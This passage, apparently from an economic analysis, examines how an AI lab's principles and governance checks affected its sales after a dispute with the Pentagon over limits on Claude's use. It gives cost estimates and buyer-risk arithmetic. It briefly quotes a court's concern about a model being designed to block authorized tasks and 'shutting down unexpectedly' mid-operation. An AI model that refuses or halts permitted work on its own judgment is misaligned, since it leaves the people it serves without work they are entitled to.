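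The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Reuters reports that Anthropic put the cost of the designation at billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic has a reason to estimate generously because it is suing over the losses, but if the figure is roughly right, most of the loss probably came from customers other than the Pentagon. A contractor that spends $10 million a year on AI and earns $1 billion from military work will not risk that work for a model it likes slightly better. Even under the narrower ruling, it may prefer to buy from one lab for all its work rather than keep Claude for civilian projects only.

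Anthropic may also have won customers who admired its refusal. Its total sales cannot show whether it did, because large gains or losses from the refusal could go unnoticed in revenue that grows by 45% in a quarter. To offset $3 billion of lost sales, Anthropic would have needed $3 billion of sales at the same margin from customers it would not otherwise have won.

The political risk continued after the court rulings. Mowshowitz's headings for the risks in Anthropic's October prospectus include "Supply Chain Risk," twice, and "We're Too Safety," which suggests that the company warned investors its caution could be costly. After the accusation of ideological posturing, Anthropic had both political and financial reasons to sound like a normal company in that filing.

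### When buyers fear a seller's principles

Glaeser and Shleifer predicted that governments that are bad at monitoring contracts would prefer to deal with nonprofits, which have less reason to cheat for money. The Pentagon also could not fully inspect Claude, but it had a different worry. The court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

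Contract failure theory assumes that buyer and seller agree on what good quality is, and that only the seller's greed threatens it. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which uses were acceptable. Anthropic's strong principles therefore made it a less reliable supplier to the Pentagon, even if they made it more reliable to other customers.

Suppose a bank would lose $2 billion if its AI supplier misused its data. The bank thinks the chance of this is 5% with an unchecked lab and 1% with a checked one, so it would pay up to $80 million more for the checked lab. A military buyer would lose the same amount if its supplier blocked a use in the middle of an operation. It would pay up to the same premium for an unchecked lab if it thinks the chance of being blocked is 1% there, compared with 5% at a checked lab.

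A check such as Anthropic's trust also makes a lab's promises of restraint more believable but its promises of unrestricted use less so. If Anthropic's chief executive had accepted the Pentagon's terms, a board majority chosen by the trust could later have restored the prohibitions. When a founder with full control promises a buyer unrestricted use, nobody else in the company can overrule that promise, though the founder may still break it.

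However, the dispute did not test the trust. In February 2026 trust appointees did not yet hold a majority on Anthropic's board, and Amodei was the one who publicly refused to back down. Hegseth objected to the limits on Claude's use, and a founder-controlled lab with the same limits might have received the same treatment. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would accept a large loss to keep a restriction they believed in, but it does not show whether overseers could force them to accept one they opposed.

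### Governments that reward restraint

Other public officials have helped checks survive, as the attorneys general did in OpenAI's restructuring. California, New York and the European Union have laws that draw on the labs' own safety policies. These laws can help a cautious lab more than a contract would, because they impose some of the same costs on its rivals.

A government's favor can also be short-lived. Anthropic went from having a Pentagon contract to being designated a risk in only eight months, under the same president. Attorneys general and legislatures change too. A lab that relied on governments to pay for its restraint would need several of them as customers, so that one could turn against it without ruining it.

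A hostile government could make the size condition harder to meet. If the government and contractors that follow its lead make up a fifth of the market and refuse to buy from a checked lab, the lab has to cover its fixed costs from sales to everyone else. It would then need 10% of the remaining customers' spending in the $1,000 billion market, instead of 8% of all customers' spending, and half of the remaining customers' spending in the $200 billion market.
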